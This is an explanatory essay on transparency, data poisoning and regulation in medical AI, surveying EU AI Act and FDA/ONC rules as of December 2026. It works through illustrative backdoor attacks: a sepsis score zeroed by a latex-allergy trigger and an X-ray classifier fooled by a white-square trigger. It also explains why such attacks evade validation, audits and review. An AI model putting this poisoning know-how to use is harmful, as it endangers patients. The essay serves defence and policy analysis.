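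Doctors may not correct a faulty model even when they see the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian medical news site Medical Insider, reports that 223 physicians in two online experiments imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified each fictional patient as supposedly more or less sensitive to the drug, and the physicians then learned whether the patient recovered. They often kept following the wrong classification, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all. Hospitals should therefore count outcomes systematically rather than rely on doctors' impressions.

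### Should medicine use opaque models at all?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that existing explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy, transparent or fair, and that careful validation would do more for patients. The Jabbour trial, published two years later, supports the first claim.

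Ghassemi does think explanations can help auditors find a system's flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers one of her talks. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests doing this by pooling explanations over many patients. An oddity that recurs across many heat maps is much harder to dismiss than one that appears in a single map. An auditor might compare the features that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to incorrect ones. If age dominated the missed pneumonias but not the ones the model caught, the auditor would know which patients to examine next.

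In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against such criticisms. Rudin agrees with the critics that added explanations are unreliable, but she concludes that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions. She rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful entries such as age and laboratory values, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, and those corrections improved accuracy much more.

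Her argument is weaker for scans, which have no short list of meaningful inputs. She says developers can make image models somewhat easier to interpret without losing accuracy, for example by having a model compare a new case with known ones.

Defenders of opaque models reply that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it is opaque will harm patients it would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

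Others answer that accuracy in a test is not the same as benefit to patients. A doctor who understands a slightly less accurate model may use it better, for instance by recognising when it doesn't apply to a particular patient.

The comparison with aspirin also fails when someone has tampered with the model. A trial of aspirin tests the same chemical that patients later take, whereas a backdoored model behaves differently when its input contains a secret signal. Validation therefore guards well against ordinary error but not against an attacker who has planned for it.

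### Would a readable model be safe if its data were poisoned?

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that patient safety may require replacing opaque models with interpretable ones that have built-in constraints, even if some accuracy is lost. However, interpretability does not prevent poisoning. The warfarin calculator corrupted by fabricated patient records was a linear regression, one of the most interpretable kinds of model. In the patient-monitoring experiment, tampering damaged logistic regression far more than a random forest, which is much harder to interpret.

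The advantage of a readable model is that someone might see the damage from poisoned data. Suppose a hospital uses a points-based scoring system for sepsis that raises an alert at 6 points. The table shows the scoring system that training would produce from clean data and from each of two poisoned datasets.

| Finding | Clean data | Poisoned against older patients | Poisoned with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
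| Raised lactate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Low blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Age over 75 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latex allergy | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The backdoor switches off the alert for anyone with a recorded latex allergy. Any doctor who read the score would question this rule, because a latex allergy doesn't protect against sepsis. The other attack gives one point for age instead of two, which is much harder to spot because both values look reasonable. An 80-year-old with raised lactate and a fever then scores 5 instead of 6, which is too low to trigger the alert. To notice the change, the hospital would need a comparison, such as published research or a score trained on its own verified records.

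Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients with pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a readable model in which they could adjust the weight for asthma. They could recognise the problem because it contradicted medical knowledge. This kind of check is less useful against an attacker, who would try to plant an error that agrees with medical knowledge.

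A model that shows similar training images to explain its output could offer some of the same protection for scans. If it classified an X-ray as healthy because the image resembled a particular training scan, a radiologist could open that scan and find pneumonia and a white square. This would work only if the radiologist checked the scan itself instead of trusting its label.

Fixed constraints are a stronger defence than readability, because poisoned data can't change a rule that clinicians wrote and the developer locked. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of a rule that flags antibiotics prescribed for a viral infection. They also cite logical neural networks, which combine clinical rules with machine learning and reached up to 80.52% accuracy in predicting diabetes, comparable to black-box models. But these networks learn the thresholds in their rules from data, so an attacker who poisons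 the data could change the blood sugar level above which a rule recommends treatment. The rule would still be readable, but a clinician would have to check the number to notice the change.

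## What do regulators require on poisoning and on transparency?

As of early December 2026, no rule in force in the European Union or the United States explicitly requires makers of diagnostic AI products to test them for backdoors. EU law explicitly mentions data poisoning, but the relevant duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The FDA mentions it only in draft guidance. A US transparency rule that requires software developers to disclose facts about prediction tools ends on 28 December.

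| Rule or guidance | Who it addresses | What it covers | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 13 and 15 | Makers of high-risk AI, including most diagnostic software | Data quality, information for hospitals, measures against poisoning | Yes | Law, but applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Risk management and information security in general terms | Yes | Applies now |
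| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Device makers | Names data poisoning as a threat, recommends a model card | No | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| US device cybersecurity law (section 524B) | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet | Security processes, updates, list of software components | Yes | Applies now |
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | Device makers | Threat analysis and security testing | No | Final |
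| US health IT rule HTI-1 | Developers of certified patient-record software | 31 facts about each prediction tool, plus risk management | Yes, for certification | Both duties end on 28 December 2026 |
| Transparency principles of the US, Canadian and UK regulators | Device makers | What to tell users, when and how | No | Published in 2024 |
| World Health Organization guidance on large models | Governments, developers and health services | Disclosure, independent audits | No | Published in 2024 |

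### What the EU's AI Act demands

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires a notified body (an outside assessor approved by national authorities) to assess the device before sale. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment, so an X-ray classifier would count as high-risk.

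Article 15 requires measures against data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. The legal text requires makers, "where appropriate", to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, so a company that trains on signed scans from one hospital could argue that it needs fewer checks than one that downloads images from the web. The Act does not set a maximum attack success rate or name a test. *Article 15*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and in similar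 ones for general-purpose models.

Article 15's requirement of resilience against "unauthorised third parties" also fits outside hackers better than insiders. A technician who archives scans has permission to add data, and an employee of the maker is not obviously a third party. The article's sentence on data poisoning does not repeat this limit, so a court would probably apply that sentence to insiders too.

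Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers training, validation and test data. Makers must know where the data came from, look for biases and gaps, and manage how they collect, label and clean the data. The data must be representative enough for the product's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The rule concerns data quality rather than security, but a maker that follows it carefully will have some of the records needed to trace poisoned samples.

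Article 13 requires instructions that let a hospital interpret the system's output and use it properly. They must state the intended purpose, the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known risks. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data, but the hospital does not get the data itself or the label history.

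### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July 2026 that the amendments were in force. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the duties so that companies would first have the necessary technical standards and guidelines.

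The omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", according to the European Parliament. This probably makes little difference to an X-ray classifier, because the software is itself the device.

Another change, which could matter more, allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where other EU law already contains similar AI-specific obligations. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the areas affected. The current Medical Device Regulation requires makers to follow the state of the art in information security and to protect software against unauthorised access. It does not mention training data or poisoning, so it would be a poor substitute for Article 15 of the AI Act unless the EU added rules on both.

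Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A classifier that goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years.

### What the FDA asks of device makers

The FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, such as administrative tools and electronic patient records. Some decision-support software is also exempt, but software that analyses medical images is not.

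One condition of that exemption is a transparency rule. Doctors must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed another part of its policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will not enforce device rules against certain tools that give a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

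For software that remains a device, the main document on AI is the FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality and cybersecurity among the guidance's themes. The draft recommends that makers describe how they collected and labelled their data, report performance by patient group and consider giving users a model card. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning among the threats.

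The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance and had put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its previous agenda. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will not be binding, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

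Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to have a plan for dealing with newly found vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and give the FDA a list of its software components. That list might name the programming library used to run a model, but it would not show who supplied the training images. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends an analysis of likely threats and several kinds of security test, including penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device.

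FDA reviewers already go further than these documents might suggest. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some questions are about products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The firm advises companies on such submissions, so it has an interest in presenting them as demanding, but it also sees correspondence that is not public.

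The FDA has not settled its approach to devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. In August it published a discussion paper asking how to assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Draft guidance on the subject is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

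### The end of the US disclosure rule for prediction tools

Many prediction tools reach doctors through electronic patient record software. A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals had certified software (cited in ASTP/ONC, 2025).

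ONC's HTI-1 rule has required developers since January 2025 to give users 31 "source attributes" for each prediction tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to analyse and reduce risks, including security risks. They could have treated poisoning as one of these risks, but the rule did not prescribe a test for it.

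A later rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. Developers of certified software therefore remain legally bound by the duties for about three more weeks.

ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, including those for audit reports, data integrity and tamper-resistant event logs. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removed 14 and kept the basic privacy and security requirements. Event logs are probably more useful than model cards for investigating poisoning, because they can show who changed a diagnosis and when.

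### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend that makers tell doctors and patients what a device is for, how well it works, what biases and gaps it is known to have and, where possible, how it reaches its results. They also recommend updating this information as the device changes. The principles mainly address safe use and do not explain how to verify the training data.

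The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which process text, images and other data, advises governments to require independent audits of widely used models after release. It also recommends that the auditors publish results broken down by age, race and disability. Developers are legally required to undergo these audits only if a country passes its own law. The guidance also warns that cyberattacks could make such models less trustworthy.

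Security guidance is more specific about poisoning. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives regulators and companies a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences but does not set requirements. In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the UK, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended that AI developers track the provenance of their data and use hashes and digital signatures.

CR515, a 2025 report from the standards body AAMI, covers security problems specific to machine learning in medical devices. The FDA has formally recognised the report, and manufacturers may use it when preparing a submission but do not have to. In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which represents US health organisations, previewed a series of AI security guides for release in 2026. Their subjects include device design and risks from suppliers.

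### One X-ray classifier under both sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a pneumonia classifier on the 10,000 chest X-rays from the earlier example, including the 100 falsely labelled scans with a white square. The company doesn't know about the attack and launches the product in the EU and the United States in late 2028, after the AI Act's duties have begun.

The company is most likely to find the attack while preparing the data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires it to manage how people label the scans. The company could discover that one account had changed 100 labels by keeping a log of changes and searching it, but Article 10 does not specify either step. The FDA's draft recommends that the company describe its labelling process, which it could do accurately without discovering the attack.

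The company then has to consider threats. Under Article 15, it might run a filter that looks for unusual clusters of images, which could well find the white squares, or it might conclude that access controls at the hospitals are enough. In the US, a reviewer may ask about data poisoning, and the company can describe the same controls. In both cases, the company can respond without searching the finished model for a trigger.

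Next comes the outside assessment. A notified body can get access to the training data where it needs this for its work, and can demand further tests or run its own. If it had radiologists relabel 300 randomly chosen scans, the chance of drawing at least one of the 100 poisoned ones would be

$$1-\frac{\binom{9{,}900}{300}}{\binom{10{,}000}{300}}\approx 95\%.$$

The radiologists would expect to find about three poisoned, mislabelled scans, and someone might notice that all three had the same white square. If the trigger were faint, they would see only three labelling errors among several others. The Act does not require a notified body to relabel any scans, and a thorough body might choose to spend its time on other checks.

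An FDA reviewer normally works from the company's documents and test results rather than the training images. Most AI devices reach the US market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. To show this for the classifier, the company would test it on scans not used in training. None of those scans contain the square, so the classifier would pass with its clean accuracy of about 90%.

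The hospital receives instructions that report this accuracy correctly. HTI-1 would probably have added little even if it had remained in force, because it covered tools that came with certified patient-record software, and radiology departments often buy image classifiers separately.

Poison can also enter through updates. The FDA lets a maker agree on future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the company must specify and validate the changes, then carry them out exactly as planned. The company can then retrain the classifier on new scans without a new submission. If those scans contain poison, the plan's tests are the only check before release. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes that the maker described at the first assessment. A regulator could require plans to include a search of the label log before each retraining,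 without reviewing every update.

Once a product is on the market, both legal systems require its maker to report serious incidents. A missed pneumonia would be reported only if someone discovered it and suspected the software instead of treating it as an ordinary error. Even then, the report would describe only one missed diagnosis, and investigators would need several such cases, along with the scans, to notice the white square.

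### Do regulators really not require adversarial testing?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that regulators do not require adversarial testing of medical AI but should. They are right about the formal rules for the X-ray classifier in December 2026, because Article 15 does not yet apply to it, US law does not mention poisoning, and FDA guidance is only a recommendation.

The claim is too strong as a general statement, though. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A hospital chatbot may run on such a model. The tests target large-scale harms, so they might not reveal false information about one drug, and they do not cover what a hospital's supplier later adds through fine-tuning.

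The claim also understates what the FDA can demand in practice. A company that ignores a reviewer's question about poisoning risks a delay or a refusal, so a recommendation can work much like a requirement. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens or what answers the agency accepts, because most of the correspondence is confidential.

From August 2028, makers of medical AI in the EU will find it hard to show that their measures detect poisoning if they have never tested them on poisoned data. Article 15 of the AI Act may therefore lead to such testing, although it doesn't explicitly require it. The amount of testing will depend on the technical standards and on whether the Commission uses its new power to limit the Act's requirements for devices.

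A law that required "adversarial testing" without defining it might do little against backdoors. A company could comply by testing only for evasion attacks, or by hiring penetration testers, who would look for ways into the software rather than for a trigger in the model's parameters. A useful requirement would have to specify the attack, the attacker's assumed access and the result that counts as a pass.

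One practical version would test the company's process instead of searching the finished model. An assessor could plant 100 known poisoned scans in a copy of the training data and count how many the company's checks find. This would not prove that the real data are clean, and the company might tune its filters to the triggers the assessor usually uses. But it would expose a company with no working checks, and nobody would have to guess a real attacker's trigger.

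### The case for lighter rules

Money is the most concrete argument. ONC puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. Pennic gives the calculation behind this figure, which is $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%:

$$\frac{108.1}{0.07}\approx 1{,}544\ \text{million dollars}.$$

The savings estimate covers all the removed and revised criteria, so it does not show what the model cards alone cost. It counts only compliance savings and does not subtract any harm from worse information. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

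ONC also doubts that the disclosures worked. According to Nonalgorithmic, it found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

Keeping an accurate product off the market can hurt patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could slow access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would bear the costs. The Chamber does support requiring more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose wrong outputs could do more harm. On that basis, a classifier that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans would need less testing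 than one that reports results without a radiologist.

The complaint that rules overlap is stronger in Europe, where a device maker could have to document the same risk under two laws. A regulator could also reasonably put ordinary errors first, since nobody has publicly confirmed a poisoning attack on a clinical system. A small company with a fixed budget might protect more patients by testing its model at two more hospitals than by searching for hypothetical backdoor triggers.

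### The case for stricter rules

Model cards are mainly for the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety, so low readership among clinicians is a weak reason to remove them. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of public comments opposed removal, and that some commenters identified these teams as the real readers. A doctor does not need to read about the training data if a colleague did so before the purchase.

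ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. But many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed its approach to some of them. The anti-discrimination rules require health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use. These rules might apply to an attack that harms older women, but they would do little about a backdoor triggered by a white square.

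Without a federal rule, hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to read the answers, so the change is likely to widen the gap between the two.

Vendors also have little commercial reason to search for backdoors. Buyers cannot tell a thoroughly checked model from an unchecked one, so a vendor that pays for the search may be unable to charge more for its model. Requiring all vendors to search would at least impose the cost on their competitors too.

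Outside checks can reveal problems that vendors do not publicize. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a US government pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The problems involved delay and accuracy, not poisoning, and the public learned of them only because a campaign group sued for the records.

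Many companies already have the tools to keep a label log, store hashes and name data sources, and these records also help to explain ordinary errors. Searching every model for unknown triggers costs far more than keeping such records and often fails. A regulator could require the records from every maker and reserve trials with deliberately poisoned data for products that act without a doctor's review or that many hospitals use.
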